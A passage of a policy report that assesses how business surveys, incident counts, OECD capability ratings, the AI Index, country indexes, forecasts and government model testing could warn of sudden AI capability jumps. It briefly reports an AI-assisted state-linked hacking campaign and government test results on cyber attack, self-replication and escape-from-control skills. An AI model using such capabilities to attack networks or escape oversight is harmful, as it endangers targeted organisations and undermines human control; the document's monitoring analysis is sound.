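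The question about the next six months is the most likely to provide a leading indicator, because it is about the future. A July 2026 working paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis compared businesses' expectations with what happened. In the third quarter of 2023, their answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, as TechInformed reports. Later forecasts were more accurate. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

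Firms are now fairly good at predicting their own adoption, which helps anyone planning for training or demand for AI services. But a retailer in Ohio cannot know what Anthropic is testing. In spring 2026, about 42% of businesses in the information industry, which includes software publishers, expected to use AI within six months. The Census Bureau found no significant change in that figure from six months earlier.

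### Two changes of wording

Until autumn 2025, the bureau used the survey to ask whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services". It had chosen this narrow wording to capture substantial use and exclude minor tasks such as drafting emails. On 17 November 2025, the bureau began asking whether a business used AI in "any of its business functions". A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write advertisements should have said no to the old question and yes to the new one.

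The share saying yes rose from just under 10% to 17.3% when the wording changed. Under the old wording it had risen by 3.9 points in a year, so the new wording added about as much as two years of growth. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows that among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12% said yes in September 2025 and about 30% by February 2026. By October 2026 it was about 40%. The rise from 30% to 40% reflects growth in reported use, since the question had stayed the same since November, but most of the earlier rise probably came from the new wording.

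Allen finds that reported use rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing when the question changed, so no single correction factor can join the old series to the new one for every industry. A US government shutdown also stopped the bureau from collecting data between 6 October and 16 November 2025. An automatic alarm for unusual growth would have gone off in December for a reason unrelated to AI.

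The old wording had caused the opposite mistake a few months earlier. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the survey's results headed "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies", which showed reported use among those firms slipping from about 14% to 12%. The chart was accurate, but a reader who took it as evidence that AI itself was stalling would have been wrong. Seven months later Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos Preview.

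The second change came on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI", except in statutes. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities. The order, however, gives its term the existing legal definition of AI, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), so the term can legally cover software as ordinary as a spam filter.

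Since 19 October 2026 the survey has asked whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that people formerly called it artificial intelligence. Its examples include "virtual SI agents for customer service". A business owner who skims the question might well answer no because the firm uses only a chatbot, which the owner doesn't think of as superintelligence.

The first two rounds with the new term show no clear sign of this. The share saying yes was 24.6% in the last round with the old term, then 24.2% and 25.0%. The initial fall of 0.4 points could be chance, since two rounds of this size can easily differ by 0.7 points. But use had been rising by about half a point a round since July. If that trend had continued, the two new figures would have been about 25.1% and 25.6%, which is 0.9 and 0.6 points higher than they were.

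Comparing each panel with its own earlier answers gives a better check. The first panel to see the new wording had last answered 12 weeks earlier, when 21.8% of its businesses reported using AI. That share rose by 2.4 points, and the next panel's rose by 2.6. In the six rounds before the change, the 12-week increase had ranged from 1.8 to 3.2 points. The new wording may have lowered the figure by perhaps half a point, but an effect of several points looks unlikely.

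Results for smaller groups are easier to misread. Among health care and social assistance businesses, reported use fell from 27.6% to 24.6% in the first round with the new term. The change in wording may not have caused the drop, since reported use in the sector had also fallen by three percentage points in February, when the wording hadn't changed.

The order could cause more trouble for other data. Agencies now mix the two terms, sometimes on the same web page, and California's governor has told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Anyone who measures government interest in AI by searching federal documents for "AI" will find a sudden fall in autumn 2026. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). If a new definition covers different systems from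 the present one, the survey could have a third break in about a year.

### Why estimates of AI use run from 18% to 88%

Surveys of AI use give very different figures for roughly the same months. Allen compares three American surveys from late 2025. In the Census Bureau's survey, 18% of firms use AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey of individuals, 41% of the workforce say they use generative AI in their jobs. Executives' responses to the Atlanta Federal Reserve's Survey of Business Uncertainty imply that 78% of workers are employed at firms that use AI.

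The first reason for the gap is that some estimates count firms and others count workers. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of the total and employ 56% of workers. Large firms use AI more, so estimates that count workers are higher than those that count firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that, from the same answers to the same question, the rate of AI use is 18% when every firm counts equally and 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

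A large firm is also more likely to be able to answer yes because it has more departments where AI might be in use. Suppose each department of any firm has a 5% chance of using AI, independently of the others. The chance that at least one department uses AI is then 5% for a firm with one department and 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%, for a firm with 50.

Survey results also depend on who answers. Executives may know of AI projects that a bookkeeper filling in a government form does not. About one in ten respondents to the Census Bureau's survey say they don't know whether their business uses AI. Allen adds that senior leaders may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms use AI. More than two thirds of the executives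 use it regularly, but they average only 1.5 hours a week.

Stanford HAI's figure of 88% combines most of these effects. It is the share of respondents to a mid-2025 McKinsey survey who said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. The survey covered about 2,000 people around the world, more than a third of whom worked for companies with annual revenue above $1 billion. The figure describes such organisations reasonably well, but it is a poor estimate for all businesses. It can also rise by only 12 more percentage points, however capable the models become.

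The European figures are closer to the American one for firms. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. Britain's Office for National Statistics surveys businesses of every size each fortnight, and 23% reported using AI in late September 2025. *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the OECD's 2026 outlook gives 20% for firms with at least ten employees across OECD countries, and 52% for those with at least 250. Many of those countries are also in Eurostat's total, so the OECD's 20% does little to confirm Eurostat's.

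| Survey | What the figure measures | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old wording | US firms using AI to produce goods or services | September 2025 | just under 10% |
| Census Bureau, new wording | US firms using AI in any function | December 2025 | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | Same, with larger firms counting for more | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
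| Eurostat | EU firms with ten or more employees | 2025 | 20% |
| Office for National Statistics | UK businesses | September 2025 | 23% |
| OECD | Firms with ten or more employees | 2025 | 20% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | US workforce using generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | US workers at firms that use AI | November 2025 | 78% |
| McKinsey, in the AI Index | People whose organisation uses AI | mid-2025 | 88% |

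These figures are mostly compatible because they measure different things. An official choosing where to offer small firms help with AI should use the count of firms, while one who wants to know how many workers could come across AI in their jobs should use the measures weighted by employment. A figure of 18% from one source and 78% from another do not show that AI use has soared.

Household surveys are slower. The Census Bureau surveyed about 30,000 households on AI in June 2025 and released the answers on 23 April 2026 (*New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey*, 2026). By then, Anthropic had made Mythos Preview available to its partners. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* reports later results from the same programme, in which about 55% of workers used AI in their jobs, most often to find information, write text and generate ideas. About a third of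 those who had used it in the previous week said it made their tasks one to two hours faster (Stepler, *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, 2026).

### Jobs

Labour statistics reflect capability less directly than figures on use do. Before a model reduces employment at a firm, the firm has to adopt it, find out what it can do, reorganise some work around it and then decide to hire fewer people or dismiss some. Any of these steps can take months.

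The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI affected their total number of employees over the previous six months. Tabarrok (2026) compares the two rounds in *AI and Employment*.

| Effect on number of employees | December 2023 to February 2024 | November 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

Between the two rounds, companies released the first reasoning models and the best score on Epoch's general index rose by well over ten points, yet the answers about jobs barely changed. Tabarrok's headline, "So Far, So Good", is fair as a comment on jobs, but the table is not evidence that little had changed in AI.

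In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives report that AI has had no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. On average, though, they predict that it will cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three, while employees predict a rise of 0.5%. Officials can't learn much from such forecasts when the two groups disagree about the direction of change.

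A cut of that size would also be hard to see in national statistics. American employers have about 160 million people on their payrolls, so a 0.7% cut is about 1.1 million jobs, or roughly 31,000 a month over three years. The official estimate of the monthly change in jobs has a margin of error of more than 100,000, and interest rates, trade and immigration also affect the number of jobs.

Special surveys can cover AI directly, but they take a long time. The OECD questioned more than 5,000 workers and 2,000 firms in seven countries about AI in early 2022 and published the main findings in March 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the survey and its publication. The findings were a careful account of how workers in banking and manufacturing felt about earlier kinds of AI, but by then most readers wanted to know about the kind behind ChatGPT.

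American officials and legislators have proposed better data. In September 2026 the Census Bureau sought approval to add three more AI questions to its two-weekly survey, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026). They cover generative AI, AI's effect on the number of employees and its effect on new employees. The last question is useful because a firm can stop hiring long before it dismisses anyone. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would make large companies report AI-related job losses to the Department of Labor every quarter. This would give faster and more detailed figures. However, each company would have to judge which losses were due to AI, and some might blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

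New survey questions are slow to produce results, even after they are approved. The White House budget office, which has to approve federal surveys, cleared the latest set of extra AI questions in May 2025 on condition that the Census Bureau finish testing them, according to the bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* request. The bureau began asking them in November and published the results in April 2026, 11 months after the approval.

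All of this would make it easier to see AI's effects on work before they reached the unemployment rate. A survey question about hiring, asked every two weeks, may even be a leading indicator of those effects, though it would still lag behind advances in the models.

### Incident counts

Counts of AI incidents seem more directly related to danger than any other official statistic. The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which the development or use of an AI system leads to harm, such as injury, a violation of rights or damage to property. It defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

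The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses news articles to track harm and possible harm from AI. It draws on Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 English-language articles a day. Software picks out articles that appear to describe such cases, groups those about the same event and labels each group by country, industry and type of harm. Because nobody has to submit reports, the monitor can cover many countries cheaply and add a case within days.

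Stanford HAI uses a different source, the AI Incident Database. People submit reports to it, mostly news articles, and editors decide which ones describe a new incident. The database recorded 233 incidents in 2024, up 56% from 2023, and 362 in 2025, up 55%. Such steady growth would not warn anyone of a jump in capability, although companies released reasoning models in 2024 and greatly improved them in 2025.

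It is not even clear that harm rose by 55%. An event enters either collection only if a journalist reports it and someone or something then picks the report out:

*recorded incidents = actual incidents × share that the press reports × share of those that the collector finds*

If actual incidents rose by 10% and journalists became 41% more likely to report each one, the count would rise by about 55%, since 1.10 × 1.41 is about 1.55. The count would rise by the same amount if incidents rose by 55% and journalists were no more likely to report them, so nobody can tell from the total alone which happened.

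News coverage can also fall while harm grows. The first theft from a company using a cloned voice was international news, but the thousandth may not make a local paper, so a count based on news can level off just as the crime becomes routine. Harms that victims notice and are willing to talk about are also more likely to be counted. A company may never learn that an intruder used AI, and if it does, it has good reasons to keep quiet.

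A rising incident count is also weak evidence about the risk of each use. In the year to September 2025, the share of American firms using AI grew by 68%, as measured by the Census Bureau's old survey question. If use worldwide grew at a similar rate, recorded incidents per user fell slightly in 2025. This comparison is crude, because most incidents don't involve firms in that survey, but readers who see only the total may assume that incidents per user rose.

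Incident collections are useful for learning what kinds of harm occur, and a regulator who reads the cases may spot a new type of fraud early. But they warn of capability jumps late, because an incident exists only after somebody has caused harm with the new ability. Hazards are more promising because they can be recorded before any harm occurs, but an article warning about a new model typically appears when its developer announces the model. A surge of hazards after 7 April 2026 would mainly have reflected newspaper coverage of Mythos Preview.

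### If organisations set the pace

The best argument for tracking AI use and jobs is that they may matter more than capability. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects more than capability will. They still call the technology transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research.

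Much of the evidence above supports them on the economy. A hospital that wants to use a better model has to buy it, check it, train staff, connect it to patient records and decide who is liable for mistakes. The model can improve three times before the hospital finishes. That would explain why AI's scores have risen so fast while most businesses in the Census Bureau's survey still report not using AI, and why nine in ten executives see no effect on jobs or productivity.

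On this view, adoption is the slowest step, so it determines when the effects arrive. Surveys of adoption would then give warning of economic disruption, because firms would report wider use and slower hiring before unemployment rose. Someone who watched only benchmarks would expect the disruption too early. This is a strong case and a good reason to fund the surveys properly.

These statistics give much weaker warning of harm that takes only one user. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign in which hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, used its coding tool against about 30 organisations. Anthropic said that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that the hackers broke into a small number of the targets. The hackers could do this without waiting for an industry to retrain its staff. Anthropic made the campaign public in November. It counts as one entry in an incident database,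 the same as a chatbot's offensive reply.

Surveys of AI use have almost no chance of detecting a dangerous capability that only a small group of firms has. The United States has about six million firms with employees, and about 20,000 of them answer the Census Bureau's survey in a typical two-week round. If 100 American firms had AI that could break into defended networks, one of them would respond about once every three rounds, and its yes to the question about AI use would look the same as any other firm's.

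Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have a partial reply, since they regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks. An attacker with a new ability does harm only if defenders haven't prepared. Slow organisational change is therefore part of the danger, because a lone attacker can adopt a new model in an afternoon while a water company takes a year to replace its software. Adoption surveys could help if they included questions about defence, such as how quickly firms install security updates or whether they use AI to look for flaws in their own systems. The answers would show how much damage a jump in capability might do, but not when it would happen.

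Their argument is also weakest inside the companies that build frontier models. An AI developer doesn't have to buy its own model or wait for a supplier to explain it, and its staff are already expert users. If the danger comes from a model that the developer uses to help build the next one, most of the delays that protect the rest of the economy don't apply. A developer that tried a chatbot on a few emails in 2023 and now hands much of its research to AI agents would have given the Census Bureau the same answer both times.

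## Official ratings of AI capability and composite country indexes

The OECD's AI Capability Indicators describe what AI systems can do, regardless of who uses them or what they cost, so they are one of the few official products that could directly show a jump in capability. Whether they would show it in time to give warning depends on how the OECD sets the ratings and how often it revises them.

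### How the OECD rates AI

The OECD rates AI against human abilities because they change slowly and non-specialists understand them. It worked with a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts to choose nine abilities and write a five-level scale for each. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieving pages for a search engine. At level 5, AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. Each step up the scale is supposed to mark a difference in kind, such as coping with unfamiliar situations, and not just a higher score.

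To rate AI, the experts look first at formal tests. Tests of language and vision go back decades, but there are few for social interaction and creativity, and none for the upper levels of most scales. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains that the experts then turn to competitions and studies of individual systems, and use their own judgement where evidence is still missing.

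The OECD assigns AI a level only if AI performs reliably at that level, but it words this rule in two ways. In its account of the method, AI at a given level can simulate "all aspects" of the ability up to that level. Its *Overview of current AI capabilities* requires only "most aspects". At least one rating depended on the looser wording. Large language models had most of the language abilities at level 3, but they reasoned poorly and invented facts. The experts placed them on the border between levels 2 and 3, then gave them a 3.

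| Ability | Level | Systems behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o |
| Social interaction | 2 | Language models; social robots such as Sony's AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic AI, which follows explicit rules, for example in planning deliveries |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models |
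| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems |
| Manipulation (handling objects) | 2 | Robotic arms in factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

The reliability rule makes sense for schools and employers, the OECD's main concern. An accountancy firm can't use a system that gets its books right one time in ten. But a hacker may need only one success. If a model breaks into a network in 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give an 88% chance of getting in at least once. A model can therefore be dangerous long before the OECD's experts would call it reliable.

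### Whether a jump would change a rating

One level in the OECD's ratings of AI capability covers a lot of progress. *The OECD AI exposure measure*, a working paper from May 2026, compares AI's abilities with those that different jobs require. InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026) reports that AI already matches or nearly matches the requirements for billing clerks and data entry workers. If AI's cognitive abilities rose by one level, many more jobs would be exposed, including computing and mathematical occupations, business and finance, and parts of management and the life sciences.

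Suppose AI normally takes four years to climb one level. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview's cyber abilities jumped ahead by seven months of normal progress, which would be about 15% of a level. If we don't know where in the level AI started, a jump of that size has about a 15% chance of taking it into the next one. A higher rating wouldn't be good evidence of a jump either, because ordinary progress would change about two ratings a year across nine scales.

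The published ratings can also hide large changes in frontier models because each rating reflects the best AI system of any kind. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* put language models at only level 1 for problem solving, behind symbolic AI, and at level 2 for creativity, behind AlphaZero, which dates from 2017. Language models could have risen a whole level on either scale without changing the published rating. Since the experts already judge language models separately on some scales, publishing a separate rating for them on every scale would probably take little extra work.

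None of the OECD's nine scales measures a dangerous capability. A model could become much better at hacking or AI research than at planning deliveries or diagnosing an illness, though all four take problem solving and knowledge. The OECD also drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, but left it out of the first release.

The scale also stops at Level 5, which means full human equivalence, so the indicators cannot record abilities that people lack. The OECD says it may add such abilities later. This limit matters little while every rating is 2 or 3, but some dangerous abilities may involve doing things that no person can do.

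### The update that has not appeared

The OECD finalised the ratings in November 2024 and published them on 3 June 2025, almost nine months after OpenAI released o1-preview. The experts had considered o1-preview but judged it still too brittle for level 3 in problem solving, so the ratings showed no jump. That was a reasonable view of an early version, but OpenAI had released o3 and DeepSeek had released R1 before the ratings were published. The OECD left both models to the next edition.

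To keep up with AI progress, the OECD planned to update the ratings at the beginning of 2026, start a monthly survey of experts the same year, and begin studying research plans for signs of coming breakthroughs. It also planned to look for levels that lacked good tests and start developing tests for them in 2027.

OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, which readers were commenting on in February 2026, still described the indicators as a beta version. It named two priorities for the year: updating the indicators and linking them to jobs. The work on jobs produced the exposure measure in May. In June, the project's page, OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, listed that measure but no new ratings or expert survey. No new ratings, expert survey or results from the work on breakthroughs seem to have appeared since.

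The latest official ratings describe AI as of November 2024, so they were 17 months old when Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview and are about 25 months old now. Over those 25 months, the best score on Epoch's general index rose from about 135 to 174, though the two scores come from different versions of the index. If the exposure measure uses the published ratings, its "current" AI is also that of November 2024.

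The monthly survey would be the most useful of the plans for warning. The OECD modelled it on a University of Chicago panel of economists, who say whether they agree with a statement and how confident they are. The OECD could publish the results within weeks. It hopes the survey will show when researchers start working on abilities that were previously too difficult, so the survey could plausibly serve as a leading indicator. Its main weakness would be that most experts outside an AI company can't see the company's unreleased models.

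Other expert assessments are already updated more often. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* introduced the first interim update to the International AI Safety Report. It says reasoning models were new and had "uncertain implications" when the main report appeared in January 2025. By October, millions of people were using them every day.

### The AI Index's chapter on technical performance

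Stanford HAI's AI Index has more recent figures on capability than the OECD does. The 2026 edition came out in April 2026. Its chapter on technical performance is mainly about 2025, with some results up to March 2026. To put different benchmarks on one chart, Stanford HAI compares the best model of each year with people:

*relative performance = best model's score ÷ human score × 100%*

On OSWorld, which tests whether AI can carry out tasks on a computer, the best score rose from about 12% to 66.3%. People score about 72%, so the best model reached about 92% of human performance. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix bugs in real software, the chapter reports a rise from about 60% to nearly 100% in one year. These figures are probably percentages of human performance rather than raw scores, since the chapter gives scores of only 76% and 77% for two leading models from autumn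 2025.

These were large gains, and someone who read the chapter in April 2026 would have known that AI agents were improving fast. The chapter also comes closer to measuring dangerous capabilities than the OECD's nine scales do. It includes CyBench, a set of tasks from hacking competitions, and MLE-bench, which tests the engineering work of building machine learning systems.

The main difficulty is the chapter's annual schedule. If an edition covers the previous calendar year and comes out in April, a December gain appears after four months and a January gain after fifteen. The table uses April 2027 as the assumed publication date of Stanford HAI's next edition.

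| Jump | First edition that could include it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, September 2024 | April 2025 | 7 months |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | April 2027 | 12 months |
| Mathematics, June 2026 | April 2027 | 10 months |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | April 2027 | 7 months |

A good benchmark can become useless between two editions of the AI Index. Stanford HAI, which publishes the index, notes that tests meant to be hard for years now saturate within months. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, rose by 30 percentage points in one year. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. Only one edition of the index came out during that rise, and a single score from partway through can't distinguish a sudden jump from steady improvement.

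The chapter's finding that the top models are converging could have been falsely reassuring. It rests largely on the Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other. On the Arena's scale, a 22-point gap means voters prefer the higher-rated model about 53% of the time.

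The finding was probably right about what voters liked, but officials could learn little about danger from it. Choosing the better of two answers about a recipe doesn't show which model is better at hacking. The Arena's voters also couldn't compare models that companies hadn't released. Mythos Preview, with its jump in hacking ability, reached Anthropic's partners within weeks of those March figures.

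Benchmarks are probably more trustworthy than another of the chapter's findings suggests. Stanford HAI reports that 42% of the questions in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, are invalid. But leading models have scored above 90% on it, which would be very hard if so many of the answers were wrong. The chart behind the claim is labelled "Precision@50", which usually refers to the 50 items that a method ranks as most suspicious. If it does here, reviewers found 21 invalid questions among those 50, and 21 is less than 2% of GSM8K's test questions, which number about 1,300. Mistakes in old benchmarks are a much smaller obstacle to warning than saturation and delay.

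### How a composite index works

Governments often want a single score for how their country is doing in AI. A composite index provides one by combining many indicators, such as patents, investment, skills and laws. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) describes how the main indexes choose, group and weight their indicators. These indexes include ones from the consultancy Oxford Insights, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and Tortoise Media.

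The OECD combines 28 indicators in its OECD.AI Index. Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, the companion to the AI Index, has 42 indicators in eight groups, and experts set their weights. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) describes the method. The tool ranked the United States first among 36 countries for 2023.

Dollars, patents and laws have different units, so the producers of an index first rescale each indicator. A common method gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100:

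*rescaled score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)*

They then multiply each rescaled score by a weight and add up the results. Suppose an indicator measures the capability of the best AI model in each of three countries. In the second case below, capability doubles in all three countries. In the third, it jumps only in country A.

| Country | Value before | Rescaled | All double | Rescaled | Only A jumps | Rescaled |
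|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| B | 60 | 50 | 120 | 50 | 60 | 14 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The rescaling formula keeps only each country's position between the lowest and the highest value, so doubling every country's value doesn't change the scores, and neither does adding the same amount to each. An index rescaled this way can't show a jump that all countries share, however large.

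In the third case, Country A has tripled its capability, but its score stays at 100 because it was already at the top. Country B's score falls by 36 points although nothing there has changed. Officials in B might look for a domestic cause, while those in A would see no change in their score.

Even B's fall would be hard to notice in the total. In an index of 42 equally weighted indicators, a 36-point drop in one lowers the total by less than 0.9 points. A small revision to the investment data could have the same effect.

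Producers could avoid the first problem by using fixed limits, as the United Nations does in its Human Development Index. That index rates life expectancy on a scale from 20 to 85 years, so every country's score can rise at once. But averaging would still dilute a jump in any one indicator.

### What the country scores measure

*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) compares the OECD.AI Index scores of France and the United States with the median of the 38 countries in the index.

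| Component | United States | France | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.345 |
| Infrastructure | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Jobs and skills | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Policy environment | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.44 |
| International co-operation | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

The United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, scores exactly average on two of the five components. The OECD built the index to show how far countries have carried out its recommendations, so a law or a co-operation agreement matters as much as a laboratory. The OECD says the index isn't meant as a ranking and doesn't measure overall readiness for AI. A French official could use the table to ask why France's skills score is only average when its policy score is so high.

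The index's coverage and timing rule it out as a warning. It covers only OECD members, so China isn't in it, and DeepSeek's release of R1 could not have affected any country's score. The first edition came out in February 2026, 17 months after o1-preview, and used 2024 as its reference year. The OECD plans to update the index every year but warns that the indicators and data may change between editions, so some year-to-year movement in the scores will come from those changes.

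The IMF's AI Preparedness Index includes China, but it measures how ready a country is to adopt AI, and its scores are easy to misread as a measure of technical strength. For 2023, Tran gives 0.77 for the United States, 0.70 for France and 0.64 for China. France may well be readier than China to adopt AI, but in March 2026 the best model from Mistral, France's leading AI company, scored 1,416 on the Arena, while the best Chinese model scored 1,464.

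### Scenarios

Officials also prepare for advances in AI by writing scenarios that describe possible futures. In its work on trajectories to 2030, the OECD considers futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In 2023, Britain's Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030. In one, AI disappoints, and in another, highly capable but unpredictable AI agents emerge in the late 2020s. The British government followed these with *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026.

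Scenarios are useful for testing plans. A ministry can take the one in which progress accelerates and ask whether water companies could install security updates within a month. It doesn't need to know how likely the scenario is, and the exercise may uncover a weakness that deserves attention even if progress does not accelerate.

Scenarios can't give warning by themselves. A set that ranges from stalling to accelerating progress allows for almost any outcome, so no event can prove it wrong or trigger a warning. After o1-preview came out, one official could have concluded that progress was accelerating and another that it was merely continuing, and the scenarios wouldn't have settled the disagreement.

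Officials could turn a scenario into something closer to an indicator by attaching observable signs and dates to it. In 2025, for example, they might have agreed to plan for accelerating progress if any model completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step company range before the middle of 2026. Mythos Preview did so by April. That sign would have come too late to warn of Mythos Preview, but about five months before OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra. Good signs are easy to choose in hindsight, so officials would have to write theirs down beforehand and count the false alarms.

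### Expert forecasts

Forecasts have an advantage over scenarios because they can be checked against results. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI benchmark scores for June 2022. The forecasters expected the best model to score about 13% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but it scored about 50%. They expected 57% on MMLU, and the result was about 68%.

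The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022, with experts on AI and other risks as well as "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters put the probability of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and the AI experts put it at 8.6%. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, with 35 points.

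One unlikely event doesn't show that a forecast was bad, since events with a probability of 8.6% should sometimes happen. But these misses were all in the same direction, and a government relying on the forecasts would have been unprepared for fast progress in mathematics. It also couldn't have assumed that AI would always beat expectations, because in Steinhardt's exercise progress was slower than predicted on a test of whether image-recognition systems can withstand deliberate tampering.

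Changes in a panel's forecasts might be more useful than the forecasts themselves. If experts suddenly moved their estimates for a hacking test a year earlier, an official would have reason to ask what they had seen. But often they will have seen the same announcement as everyone else, so the revision will come after the jump. Questions about specific tests in the next few months are most likely to help, because forecasters can learn from their mistakes quickly and officials can soon see whose judgement to trust.

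## Government testing of frontier models

A few governments test frontier models, sometimes before the companies release them. These tests measure abilities directly, including dangerous ones such as hacking, and can produce results within weeks. The main testers are Britain's AI Security Institute, whose cyber results appear in the test cases above, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce.

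### Who tests, and on what terms

Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 systems and covers cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous work, safeguards against misuse, and skills that could help a model escape human control. The institute depends on companies to volunteer their models.

CAISI also tests models by agreement with developers. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often remove or weaken a model's safeguards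 for these tests, which matters because testers learn little about whether a model can write an attack if it refuses to try.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a separate, voluntary arrangement for cyber capabilities that Executive Order 14409 created in June 2026. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access before they release such a model to trusted partners. The federation objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch errors.

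Outsiders can't check much of the rest of the arrangement either. Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House finalised its testing framework on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the metrics or a start date. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

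Neither country publishes results on a fixed schedule. Britain's AI Security Institute shared its results mainly with the rest of government and AI companies in its first two years, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It has since become much more open, and published three sets of cyber results in about a month in spring 2026. CAISI has published some evaluations, including one of DeepSeek's models in autumn 2025, but these cover only a small part of its work.

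### The nearest thing to an official series on dangerous capabilities

The institute's trend report came out on 18 December 2025 and covers models released up to October. It plots the best result to date for most series. Testers normally ran each task ten times per model.

| Series | Earlier result | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
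| Length of cyber task that models complete half the time | under 10 minutes (early 2023) | over an hour (mid-2025) |
| Success on software tasks that take an expert an hour or more | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% (mid-2025) |
| Success on self-replication tasks | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% (summer 2025) |
| Score on open-ended biology questions, relative to experts with PhDs | 40% lower (2022) | 60% higher (2025) |

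These figures are much closer to what a government worried about danger needs than anything from a statistics office. They cover the right models, measure specific dangerous skills and reach the public about two months after the newest model they include. The institute also checks some results against human behaviour. For example, people without a scientific background wrote a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, using either AI or only the internet. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

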